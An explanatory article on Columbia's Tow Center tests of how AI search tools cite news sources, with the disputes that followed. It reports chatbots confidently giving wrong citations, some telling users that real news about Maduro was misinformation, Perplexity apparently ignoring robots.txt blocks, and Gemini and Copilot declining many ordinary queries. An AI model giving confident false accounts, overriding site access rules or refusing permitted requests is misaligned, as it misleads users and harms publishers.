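# The Tow Center's AI search citation studies in the debate over AI reliability and company accountability

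## What the Tow Center tested and what it found

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism is a research institute at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism. Emily Bell has directed it since its founding in 2010, according to the Tow Center's *Who We Are* page, and its staff study how technology is changing the news business. In November 2024 and March 2025, the center published two tests of AI search tools. Researchers gave the tools excerpts from news articles and asked where each excerpt came from. Most of the answers were wrong, and few included any sign of uncertainty. People have since cited the results in debates about how reliable AI is for news and what AI companies owe publishers and users.

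### How AI search tools find and credit sources

An AI search tool is a chatbot that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, usually with links. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, but someone using an AI search tool may read only the answer and never open the pages it was drawn from.

Retrieval, the step in which the tool finds those pages, doesn't always happen. OpenAI tells developers that its model can choose whether to search, depending on the prompt. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), an analysis of about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models, found that Google's Gemini answered without explicitly fetching any web page in 34% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 24%. In those cases the model writes from what it learned in training and reconstructs any source it names from that training.

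Websites have some control over retrieval through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (automated programs that read web pages) may visit which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary. To block a particular company's crawler, a publisher also has to know its name, which not every AI company makes public.

An AI search tool misattributes a passage when it credits it to the wrong article, publisher or link. This can happen in several ways. The model may invent a web address. Retrieval may bring up the wrong page, so that the answer credits the excerpt to a real article that doesn't contain it. Retrieval may also find the right words on the wrong site, because another outlet has republished the article, with permission (a syndicated copy) or without. Only the invented address is clearly a hallucination, meaning content that a language model makes up and presents as fact.

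The Tow Center counted misattributions in AI search answers but couldn't observe the retrieval step, so its error rates aren't hallucination rates. They have circulated under that name, though, including in Voronoi's *Ranked*, which charts the March 2025 figures as "AI hallucination rates".

### The November 2024 test of ChatGPT Search

The first test covered only ChatGPT Search, a competitor to Google and Bing that OpenAI had just launched. At the launch, OpenAI listed more than a dozen news partners, described the product's model as a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, and promised that any publisher could choose to appear in the results.

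Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes a test of whether ChatGPT could identify the sources of quotes. The researchers randomly selected twenty publishers. Some had deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and the rest had no tie to the company and either allowed or blocked its search crawler. The researchers took a block quote from each of ten articles per publisher and asked ChatGPT to identify the source of each of the two hundred quotes. They used only quotes that brought up the original article among the top three results in Google or Bing, so any source ChatGPT failed to identify was one that an ordinary search engine could find.

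The Tow Center gave an answer one point each for the correct publisher, date and URL, according to *Evaluating OpenAI Search Functionality*, the notes to the published data. An answer with the right publisher and a working link but the wrong date therefore counted as partly wrong.

ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong in 153 of the 200 cases. Only seven answers contained a hedge such as "it's possible" or a statement that the tool couldn't find the article. Blocked crawlers can't account for most of the errors, because only forty of the quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all forty wrong, it also got at least 113 of the other 160 wrong, or about 70%.

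The errors differed from case to case. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and had blocked all of its crawlers. When the researchers entered a quote from a Times feature about an endangered whale species, ChatGPT credited it to DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarised the whole article. Nothing in that answer was made up, since the quote did appear on the page ChatGPT cited. ChatGPT also credited a quote from MIT Technology Review, which allowed the crawler, to Government Technology, a site that had syndicated the piece.

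ChatGPT also attributed a quote from a letter to the editor in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time article about what Donald Trump's election win meant for LGBTQ+ rights. The Time article was less than three weeks old when the test appeared, too new to be in the model's training data, so the tool presumably retrieved the article and then attached the quote to it by mistake. Columbia Journalism Review reported that more than a third of the responses contained incorrect citations of this sort.

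Answers also changed from one attempt to the next. Asked about a Washington Post quote, ChatGPT first named the New York Times, gave a wrong date and offered no link. On a second try with the same prompt, it got the article, publisher and date right and supplied a working link. The researchers attributed this to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Any single score in the test therefore depends partly on chance, though 153 errors in 200 is too many for chance to explain.

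### The March 2025 test of eight tools

After the first study, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center examined whether the problem lay with ChatGPT or with AI search in general. Columbia Journalism Review published their results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* on 6 March 2025. The two researchers tested eight tools: OpenAI's ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3 (then in beta), and Google's Gemini.

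The companies have since replaced the tools that both studies tested. For instance, OpenAI's web search documentation now lists gpt-6.2-astra, which is several generations newer than the GPT-4o model behind the original ChatGPT Search. The numbers below describe the products in February 2025, when the researchers ran the test.

The researchers again used twenty publishers, with a mix of licensing deals, lawsuits and crawler policies, and randomly selected ten articles from each. They picked an excerpt from each article by hand, using only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. They then gave every excerpt to each of the eight tools and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and URL. They ran each of the 1,600 queries only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

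People then checked the answers by hand on three attributes: whether the tool had found the correct article, the correct publisher and the correct URL. Each response got one of six labels:

- Correct: article, publisher and URL all right.
- Correct but Incomplete: nothing wrong, but something missing.
- Partially Incorrect: some attributes right and others wrong.
- Completely Incorrect: every attribute wrong or missing.
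- Not Provided: the tool gave no information.
- Crawler Blocked: the publisher's robots.txt shuts out the tool's crawler.

The last label is an odd one, since it records a fact about the publisher's website where the other five grade the answer.

The scoring also differed between the two studies. In November 2024 the researchers scored publisher, date and URL. In March 2025 they scored the article instead of the date, though the prompt still asked for a date. ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 153 of 200 to 134 of 200, but the drop isn't good evidence that the product had improved, because a wrong date alone could make an answer count as wrong only in the first study.

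Across all eight tools, more than 60% of the answers were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT made 134 errors, but it signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek misattributed 115 of 200 excerpts.

"Wrong" here seems to include partly wrong answers. The technology site TechSpot, working from the study's charts, reported that 28% of ChatGPT's answers were completely correct and 57% were completely incorrect. Since 57% is 114 answers, the 134 wrong answers presumably include about twenty that were partially incorrect.

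Bad links were a large part of the problem for some tools. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Grok sometimes identified the right article but fabricated its URL, which made the answer partially incorrect at best under the scoring rules. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage, leaving the reader to find the article. More than half of Gemini's responses had fabricated or broken links. Columbia Journalism Review reported the two together, though a broken link may be a real one whose page has moved. These fabricated and broken links are the closest either study comes to measuring hallucination directly.

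Unlike the other tools, Copilot declined more queries than it answered, 104 out of 200. According to TechSpot, 16 of Copilot's 96 answers were completely correct, 14 partially correct and 66 completely incorrect. The completely incorrect answers are 33% of all its queries but 69% of those it answered, so whether Copilot is one of the better or worse tools depends on which total is used. TechSpot used the second and called Copilot roughly 70% inaccurate. That figure isn't comparable with Perplexity's 37%, which is a share of all queries.

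### Why the paid versions were right more often and wrong more often

Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month at the time and Grok 3 cost $40. Both answered more queries correctly than their free counterparts, Perplexity and Grok 2, but also had higher error rates. Columbia Journalism Review called this paradoxical and attributed it mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite wrong answer where the free ones would decline.

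There is no contradiction once declined answers enter the count. Every query ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and the three shares have to add up to 100%. If a tool declines less often, the right and wrong shares can both grow. Here is an example with invented figures, for two versions of an imaginary tool that each get 200 queries:

| | Free version | Paid version |
|---|---|---|
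| Right | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong | 70 | 90 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |

The paid version is right 50% of the time against 45% for the free one, and wrong 45% of the time against 35%. It answers thirty more questions, which adds ten right answers and twenty wrong ones. The user is better off with the free version if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer wastes only a minute or so for someone who checks every link before using it, but it can do more harm to a student who pastes the citation into an essay unread.

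The real counts for ChatGPT and Copilot follow the same pattern, although these are rival products rather than two versions of one. ChatGPT never declined to answer, and it gave more completely correct answers than Copilot (about 56 against 16) as well as more completely incorrect ones (about 114 against 66). But Copilot was less accurate on the questions it did answer, getting about 17% completely right compared with ChatGPT's 28%. Declining improves a tool's accuracy on the remaining questions only if it declines the ones it would have got wrong, and Copilot doesn't seem to have been good at identifying those.

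The paid-versus-free finding is based on only two pairs of products. Grok 2 and Grok 3 were also different models, one of them in beta, so they differed in more than price. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a paying customer gets fewer wrong answers.

### Blocked crawlers, copies and licensing deals

The researchers expected each tool to answer correctly about publishers that allowed its crawler and to decline to answer about publishers that blocked it. They could check this for five of the eight tools, because OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google had published their crawlers' names, while DeepSeek and xAI had not. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* recorded that xAI still had not disclosed a crawler name and that websites had no way to opt out.

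Contrary to expectation, ChatGPT and both versions of Perplexity sometimes gave wrong answers, or none, about publishers that allowed their crawlers, and sometimes gave right answers about publishers that blocked them. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the ninety excerpts from sites that blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, even though the publisher blocked Perplexity's crawlers, kept the articles behind a paywall, and had no deal with the company.

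This looks like evidence that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, which it said it respected. The developer Robb Knight and the magazine Wired had both reported such evidence the year before. It isn't proof, because a tool can learn about a blocked article from other pages that quote or discuss it, as Columbia Journalism Review acknowledged. But it is hard to explain ten results out of ten that way.

Access alone didn't help Copilot or Gemini much. Copilot uses BingBot, the same crawler as the Bing search engine, so a publisher can't block it without disappearing from Bing. None of the twenty publishers had blocked BingBot, so Copilot could in theory have reached everything in the test, but it declined to answer more often than any other chatbot tested. Google lets publishers block Gemini separately, under the name Google-Extended, without affecting their place in Google search. Ten of the twenty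 publishers permitted it, yet Gemini gave just one completely correct answer in two hundred. Gemini declined some queries because of a rule rather than a retrieval problem. When an excerpt seemed to concern politics, it replied that it couldn't help with elections and political figures.

Copies of articles on other sites caused problems both for publishers that blocked AI crawlers and for those that wanted to be cited. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a version of its article on Yahoo News. The Texas Tribune was a Perplexity partner and wanted the visibility, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. A publisher's robots.txt file can't prevent this because it applies only to the publisher's own site.

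Results varied widely among publishers with licensing deals, which let an AI company use a publisher's content, usually for payment. Such deals often give the company direct access to articles without crawling. OpenAI had signed seventeen with news publishers by February 2025. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the most accurately identified publishers in the test, though none of those companies' tools identified all of its excerpts correctly. The San Francisco Chronicle was also an OpenAI partner, through its owner Hearst, and allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no URL for it.

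Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether deals help on average, but the Chronicle's result shows that a deal did not guarantee accuracy. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that the intention was to present partners' content accurately, but that the AI companies had not committed to being 100 percent accurate.

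## The case that AI companies should answer for wrong citations

The Tow Center's researchers and Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, think AI companies should take responsibility for their tools' citation errors. Their argument starts with how the companies advertise their products.

OpenAI promoted ChatGPT Search as a source of "timely answers with links to relevant web sources", but Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the company did not explicitly commit to making those citations accurate. Users can't easily tell when a citation is wrong. Someone who pastes an exact quote into Google or Bing usually sees either the matching words in bold or a message that there are no results, but ChatGPT's wrong answers usually looked just like its right ones. Mat Honan, the editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, told the researchers he was familiar with chatbots making things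 up, "but I also know that most people probably don't know that". He didn't think the small disclaimers under chatbot answers were enough.

Users can check an AI answer by following its links, but they may seldom do so. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Aral, Li and Zuo also describe a large experiment, run by two of them, in which adding links to AI answers made people trust the answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and people who didn't work in technology.

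That experiment is good evidence that AI companies borrow credibility from the outlets their tools name. Columbia Journalism Review argued that a chatbot's errors damage the reputations of the publishers it cites as well as its own. When ChatGPT named Time as the source of the Orlando Sentinel's letter, for instance, a reader who objected to the letter might well have blamed Time. This harm to publishers is plausible but harder to demonstrate. The experiment measured trust in the answers, not opinions of the outlets, and neither Tow Center test involved readers.

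Publishers have no dependable way to prevent such errors. The New York Times had blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers, but ChatGPT still credited it with quotes from other publications. Cooperating with OpenAI didn't reliably help either. The Atlantic and the New York Post had licensing deals with OpenAI and allowed all of its crawlers, yet ChatGPT often got their articles wrong. ChatGPT also rarely identified quotes from Mother Jones or the Washington Post, both of which allowed OpenAI's search crawler. Honan had seen several chatbots cite rewritten versions of articles instead of the original reporting, and said publishers had "so little recourse".

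The Tow Center asked fairly little of OpenAI. It wanted ChatGPT to cite publishers accurately and consistently, and to say clearly when it couldn't get at the answer. Columbia Journalism Review described honouring robots.txt and working with some publishers as "the baseline of what a responsible company should build" into a search product. The request to disclose failures is easier to defend than the request for accuracy, because a tool could report that it hadn't found an article regardless of the publisher's crawler policy. But this assumes that the tool can detect its own failures, which Copilot's record gives some reason to doubt.

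Digital Content Next, a trade group, went further. In *The Tow Center reveals ChatGPT's major attribution errors*, Price (2024) listed four changes that OpenAI needed to make and presented them as the Tow Center's recommendations. The first was to cite original sources accurately or say when no answer is available, which is close to what the researchers wrote. The others are mostly the group's own additions: industry-wide standards that favour the original version of an article, partnerships with newsrooms beyond a few licensing deals, and tools that let publishers decide how their work appears. In *AI search has a news citation problem*, published the following March, Price (2025) urged publishers to lobby for rules requiring AI search engines to cite and link properly, and to negotiate harder over attribution and payment. The group isn't a neutral reader of the results, because its members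 stand to earn money from such negotiations.

Price and Honan disagreed about how much power publishers have. Price argued that AI search can't work well without high-quality journalism, which gives publishers leverage. Honan thought they had little until courts ruled on the copyright cases, and he worried that the rulings could go against them, for example if a judge found that using articles in a model was fair use. The Tow Center's results fit Honan's view better, since publishers with deals still got poor citations. A publisher could reply that those deals were early and that the next round should include terms on accuracy.

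Mark Howard of Time put some of the responsibility on users, telling the researchers that if any consumers believed these free products would be 100 percent accurate, "then shame on them". But the paid tools in the March 2025 test had higher error rates than the free ones. The dispute about how much users should be expected to know came up again in January 2026, this time involving a much simpler question than where a quote came from.

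### The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several AI tools about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise, answering that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's tool handled the question properly, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

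Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior". A language model learns from data collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had similarly told Barrett that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center rejected this explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The researchers concluded that the tool could have found the news all along but was inconsistent about when it searched.

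AI search tools don't search the web for every question, because searching takes computing power and slows the answer down. An automated routing system uses signals from the question and its context to determine whether the model needs outside information. The companies don't disclose how the routing works, and it probably changes often. Surprising news seems particularly hard to route correctly. An older model's training data would contain nothing to suggest that the United States had captured Maduro, so a question that assumes the capture may look like a user's mistake rather than a reason to search.

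Perplexity gave a different explanation for its error. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review took this to mean that something about the wording or context had led the system to spend less computing power on the question, and that the answer may therefore have relied on old information. If so, users had no way of knowing this.

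The Tow Center's retest doesn't establish what went wrong at OpenAI. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after reading about the failure and found that OpenAI had apparently already patched it. If he was right, the correct answer on 5 January came from a product that OpenAI had already fixed, so it is weak evidence of how erratic the routing normally is. Even then, the knowledge cutoff wouldn't excuse the failure, because ChatGPT had a search function when Wired asked its question and news organisations had already reported the capture. Marcus was describing the limits of a language model on its own, while the Tow Center was judging the product that OpenAI sells, which includes web search.

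This is why the Tow Center called the failure "a product defect". It argued that a company can't advertise web search as the way its answers stay current and then treat a failure to search as normal when someone asks a plain question about current events. The researchers wrote that accepting Wired's account would shift responsibility to users, who can't see or control the signals that decide how a tool handles their question. They also objected to the tone of the answers, because users who had read accurate news reports were told they had fallen for misinformation.

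The charge fits Perplexity better than OpenAI. Perplexity promised in its marketing that "content is sourced from the Web in real time", and it listed no exceptions. OpenAI said in its marketing only that ChatGPT would choose whether to search based on the question, so ChatGPT's failure was choosing wrongly. The Tow Center didn't tie the word "defect" to a particular law, and one news event can't show how often such failures happen.

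### Trademark claims over false attribution

Some publishers have taken a similar complaint to court under trademark law. Encyclopædia Britannica (2025) and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in a New York federal court on 10 September 2025. They alleged that Perplexity copied their work. They also objected that it showed made-up content next to their trademarks and incomplete versions of their articles without disclosing the omissions. They argued that users would think Britannica had produced or approved this material. New York Times v. Perplexity and Advance v. Cohere also include trademark claims over false attribution.

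These claims resemble the Tow Center's argument but don't depend on its tests. They also cover only part of the problem. A claim like Britannica's protects a publisher from being named as the source of something it didn't write, but not from having a chatbot credit its work to someone else, as happened to MIT Technology Review.

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, almost a year before ChatGPT Search existed. The Times and several other newspapers accuse the companies of trademark dilution, which means weakening a famous name's distinctiveness or damaging its reputation. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein declined to dismiss the dilution claims, but he didn't decide whether any dilution had taken place.

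*Journalistic Implications of AI*, an article in a student law review, argues that the Times should win on this point, but it misdescribes the Tow Center's work. As an example of the newspaper's evidence, it reports that the Times asked ChatGPT twice to identify a quote from the Washington Post, and that ChatGPT credited the quote to the Times. The Tow Center's researchers ran that test, as the article's own footnote indicates. The article also omits that ChatGPT got everything right on the second try. A reader would therefore not realize that the test was independent and its results were mixed. The example is also weak evidence of damage to the Times's reputation, since the quote was genuine reporting from another major newspaper.

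### How the 60% figure changed in the retelling

The law review's mistake is one of many. The most widely repeated figure came from March 2025, when the eight tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of requests to identify the source of a news excerpt. It doesn't measure how often AI search is wrong in general, because the researchers didn't test the questions people usually ask. They also warned that their findings were "not intended to be extrapolated to all models or news organizations".

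Some accounts kept to what the study tested. FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025) presented the study in those terms. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explained that the 60% combined completely and partially incorrect answers, a detail that most coverage left out. Nolan's *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (2025), in Fortune, described the task and limited the finding to citing news. Even so, "confidently wrong" over 60% of the time combines two results, because the 60% covers all wrong answers, including the few in which a tool expressed doubt.

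Other articles repeated the number but left out some of the detail. Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* answered "Sixty percent of the time." It also reported that all eight tools consistently guessed when they should have declined to answer, although Copilot declined more than half of its queries. TechSpot described the test correctly but then concluded that AI search engines are "inaccurate 60 percent of the time".

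Futurism opened with the claim that an astounding proportion of AI search results are "flat-out incorrect", and explained only further down that the test was about identifying articles. But it also reported that ChatGPT linked to the wrong article nearly 40% of the time and gave no link in another 21% of cases. Those two figures are more informative about the experience of using ChatGPT than the headline number.

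The most distorted press account was Gizmodo's *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for ~60% of Queries, Study Finds*. In many of the wrong answers, the tools named a real article that wasn't the right one rather than inventing a source. Gizmodo also said that AI models asked about a news event will more often than not "make up a story or get significant details wrong", but the researchers never asked about news events. It gave Grok's error rate as 97%, when the study found 94% for Grok 3.

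Material meant for policymakers and the industry also contained errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose contents don't represent its official views. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Search Engines Fabricate News Citations, Undermining Publishers* (2025) stated that over 60% of responses had wrong or broken links, but that figure was the share of answers with any kind of error. The entry classed the study as an incident on the grounds that AI outputs had caused actual harm, but the study recorded only answers given to researchers. In Digital Content Next's account, Price wrongly listed Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews among the eight tools the Tow Center tested. Price also reported that over 60% of AI-generated responses contain incorrect or misleading information.

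The label "hallucination" spread through the data publisher Visual Capitalist's chart on Voronoi, which ranked Grok 3 worst at 94%. *Hallucinations in Your Search Bar*, a note from the financial services firm Osaic, reused the chart. The note described the test accurately, including its 1,600 trials, but kept the label. Anyone who looked only at the chart could reasonably conclude that Grok 3 makes up 94% of what it writes.

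The ranking is also misleading about Copilot. Big Ideas for Small Business, an advice site, named Perplexity and Copilot as the chart's best performers, with error rates of 37% and 40%. Copilot's 40% matches its 80 completely or partially incorrect answers out of 200, and it is that low only because Copilot declined to answer so often. The site gives ChatGPT's rate as 45%, but counting it the same way as Copilot's gives 67%. It's unclear where the 45% comes from.

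Academic authors have had trouble with the figures too. Aral and colleagues write that ChatGPT Search was "confidently wrong in 146 cases" out of 200, or 73%. They seem to have taken the 153 wrong answers from November 2024 and subtracted the seven in which ChatGPT hedged, which is reasonable if all seven of those were wrong. Their summary of the second study, that AI search engines "cite incorrect news sources 60% of the time", is less accurate, because an answer that named the right article and publisher but gave a broken link also counted as wrong. At least five error rates for ChatGPT are now in circulation:

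| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 76.5% | All wrong answers, November 2024 (153 of 200) |
| 73% | Wrong answers without a hedge, November 2024, as calculated by Aral and colleagues |
| 67% | All wrong answers, March 2025 (134 of 200) |
| 57% | Completely incorrect answers only, March 2025 |
| 45% | Unclear; reported by Big Ideas for Small Business from the Visual Capitalist chart |

Aral and colleagues cite the Tow Center's numbers only as background. Their own findings come from 24,000 Google queries across 243 countries, and their proposals would extend the accountability argument beyond news publishers. They want AI companies to link each significant claim in an answer to the passage that supports it, and to publish the error rates from their internal testing. They also want regulators to require audited reports from the largest platforms, with measured rates of unsupported claims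 and the number of complaints on each topic. The companies would then have to measure and disclose their own errors, work that outside researchers did in these two studies by checking answers by hand.

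## The case against drawing broad conclusions: company replies and objections to the method

The AI companies have said little publicly about the Tow Center's findings. OpenAI came closest to criticising the method. When the researchers asked for comment in November 2024, a spokesperson replied that misattribution was hard to address "without the data and methodology that the Tow Center withheld", and that the study was "an atypical test of our product". The rest of the statement described how OpenAI helped its 250 million weekly users find publishers' work. Columbia Journalism Review answered that the researchers had described their method and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication.

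OpenAI couldn't investigate individual errors without seeing the excerpts, so its complaint was fair until the Tow Center put the data online with the article. OpenAI then had more than three months to examine the data before the second study appeared. Its statement on that study was nearly identical to the first, except that it dropped both objections and raised the number of weekly users to 400 million. It pointed to no mistake in the data. Neither statement explained why ChatGPT so rarely indicated that it couldn't find an article, or why it also gave wrong citations for publishers with OpenAI contracts.

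Microsoft replied in 2025 that it respects robots.txt and honours the directions of websites that don't want their content used with its AI models. None of the twenty publishers had blocked Microsoft's crawler, so the study contained no charge that Copilot had ignored such directions. Microsoft didn't explain why Copilot declined more than half of its queries or got most of the others wrong. The other companies, including Perplexity, did not respond, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

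### Perplexity's defence in court

Perplexity did set out a defence a year later, but against a different complaint. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued it in December 2025, alleging among other things that its answers reproduced their articles. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 27 February, attributed any infringing answers to "highly atypical, litigation-driven 'user' behavior". The newspapers had asked, for example, for the first five paragraphs of an article.

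The argument relies on a copyright rule that a defendant infringes directly only if its own deliberate conduct causes the copying. In a 2008 case about the cable company Cablevision, a federal appeals court held that customers, not the company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on its remote video recorder. Perplexity says its users likewise start the process and its system responds automatically. Perplexity had already used the phrase "atypical usage" against Encyclopædia Britannica, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025).

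The argument that the user ordered the output concerns copies that somebody asked for. It sounds like OpenAI's objection, but it doesn't apply to the Tow Center's tests because nobody in them asked for a wrong citation.

The trademark part of the case is closer to the Tow Center's subject, because the Times alleges that Perplexity shows made-up content under the newspaper's trademarks. Perplexity objected that the complaint gave almost no examples, and the Times amended it. In a renewed motion that April, Perplexity (2026) counted two alleged hallucinations, one credited to the review site Wirecutter and one to the sports publication The Athletic, both owned by the Times, and said the complaint gave no example credited to The New York Times itself. Perplexity argued that it needs to see such outputs in context, partly to check whether someone manipulated the system to produce them. That is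 a reasonable request for a defendant, and much the same as what OpenAI wanted in 2024.

Publishers have had more success when they supplied more examples. In November 2025 a judge refused to dismiss trademark claims against the AI developer Cohere over hallucinated articles displayed with publishers' trademarks, as Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains. Perplexity argues that its own case is different because the Cohere complaint listed numerous false attributions and showed the trademarks in Cohere's advertising.

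Perplexity also argues that putting "nytimes" and a link beside an answer merely identifies the source, a use that trademark law permits. But this defence seems to depend on the citation being right, because a newspaper's name doesn't identify the source of something the newspaper never published.

### An unusual task, and excerpts that Google could find

OpenAI never explained why it called the Tow Center's test atypical. Presumably it meant that few people paste an excerpt into a chatbot and ask where it came from. The researchers acknowledge that their design "may not reflect typical user behavior". In a survey for the 2026 *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, people's reasons for using AI for news included speed (39%), summarising complicated stories (36%) and compiling stories from different outlets (35%).

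The Tow Center's test reverses the usual process of an AI search tool. If someone asks what happened in parliament today, the tool looks for pages and then writes from the ones it found, so it already has a link for each. In the test, the tool was given an excerpt and had to find the article it came from. If it turned the excerpt into a few search terms instead of searching for the exact words, it could easily miss an article that Google would find at once. A tool could do badly on this task and still credit its sources properly when answering an ordinary question.

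The researchers answer that ordinary search does the task easily, and that a tool that can't do it should decline to answer or indicate uncertainty. Plagiarism Today, which expected people to call the test unfair, likewise argued that even if chatbots aren't suited to finding quotes, presenting a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing. The point about declining is strong because Copilot declined 104 queries in the same test, which shows that the task didn't force tools to guess.

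The way the researchers picked the excerpts weakens the comparison with ordinary search. For the second study, they kept only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so Google was guaranteed a perfect score. Columbia Journalism Review didn't report how many excerpts they discarded, so readers can't estimate from the article how Google would have done on excerpts chosen without checking its results first. The standard was also easier for Google, which passed if the article appeared anywhere in the top three, leaving a person to choose the right link, while the AI search tools had to give a single answer.

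So the study can't show how much better Google is than AI search at this task. But the filter probably didn't inflate the AI tools' error rates. If anything, it lowered them, since articles that are hard to find with Google are presumably hard to find with AI search too.

### Articles the tools weren't supposed to read

Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so the researchers didn't expect a correct answer to every query. The 2024 study found too many errors for blocking to explain. According to Plagiarism Today's breakdown of the March 2025 results, publishers had blocked ChatGPT's crawler from 70 of the 200 articles, and ChatGPT gave wholly or partly wrong answers about 63 of them, or 90%. That leaves 71 of its 134 errors for the other 130 articles, whose publishers appeared to allow the crawler. Blocking evidently made a difference, but the error rate on those articles was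 still 55%.

The researchers could see each publisher's robots.txt file but not other blocking tools it might use, such as those sold by Cloudflare and TollBit. Some of the 71 errors involving publishers that appeared to allow access may therefore concern articles that ChatGPT couldn't reach. The researchers list this among the study's limitations.

A block also doesn't excuse a wrong answer, since the tool can decline to answer. Gemini declined for 25 of the hundred articles whose publishers blocked it and gave wrong answers about 73. Blocking can even make a tool look better than it should. Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had blocked its crawlers. Those answers may have depended on ignoring the publisher's wishes, but they counted as correct and helped give Perplexity the lowest error rate of the eight tools.

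### What a single run of 200 queries can show

The researchers ran each query only once, and they warn that anyone repeating the prompts would very likely get different outputs. This is a serious problem for individual examples but much less so for a tool's overall error rate, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out over 200 queries. For a tool that is wrong 37% of the time on average, random variation between runs would typically change the number of wrong answers by about seven at most, or three to four percentage points. A product update could shift many answers in the same direction, though, and repeating the test on the same day wouldn't capture that effect.

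The measured error rates also depend on which articles the researchers happened to pick. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For an error rate p measured on n queries, the standard approximation is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Perplexity's error rate was 37% on 200 queries, so the margin is about 6.7 points and the interval runs from roughly 30% to 44%. Grok 3's error rate was 94%, and its interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%.

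That formula treats the 200 queries as independent, but they used ten excerpts from each of twenty publishers, and a publisher's crawler policy, licensing deals and syndication habits affect all ten. Once a tool has identified nine National Geographic excerpts, the tenth adds little information. If a tool got either all or none of each publisher's excerpts right, the study would have only twenty independent observations.

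The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of queries per publisher, and ρ measures how alike the results within a publisher are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Taking 0.3 as an illustrative value of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 3.7 and the intervals nearly double in width:

| Tool | Error rate | Interval if queries are independent | Interval if ρ is 0.3 |
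|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% | 30–44% | 24–50% |
| ChatGPT | 67% | 60–74% | 54–80% |
| Grok 3 | 94% | 91–97% | 88–100% |

The large gaps between tools remain even with the wider intervals. Perplexity made fewer errors than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT made fewer than Grok 3, but the three-point gap between Perplexity and Copilot could easily be chance. The intervals also account only for the choice of articles, not for how results might differ with publishers unlike the twenty in the study or with later versions of the tools.

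Results for single publishers are far less certain. ChatGPT correctly identified one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, which had a deal with OpenAI. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate with the Chronicle runs from about 0.25% to about 45%. At the low end, ChatGPT would get at least one right in 2.5% of such tests, and at the high end it would get one or none right equally often. The intervals for three and six right out of ten, roughly 7–65% and 26–88%, overlap heavily, so these scores are a weak basis for ranking publishers.

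Picking out the worst result afterwards can also mislead. According to Plagiarism Today's breakdown, ChatGPT was right about 45% of the time for the thirteen publishers that didn't block its crawler. If it was equally accurate for all thirteen, any particular publisher would have only about a 2% chance of getting one or no correct answers, but the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 26%. The Chronicle's score could therefore be due to chance.

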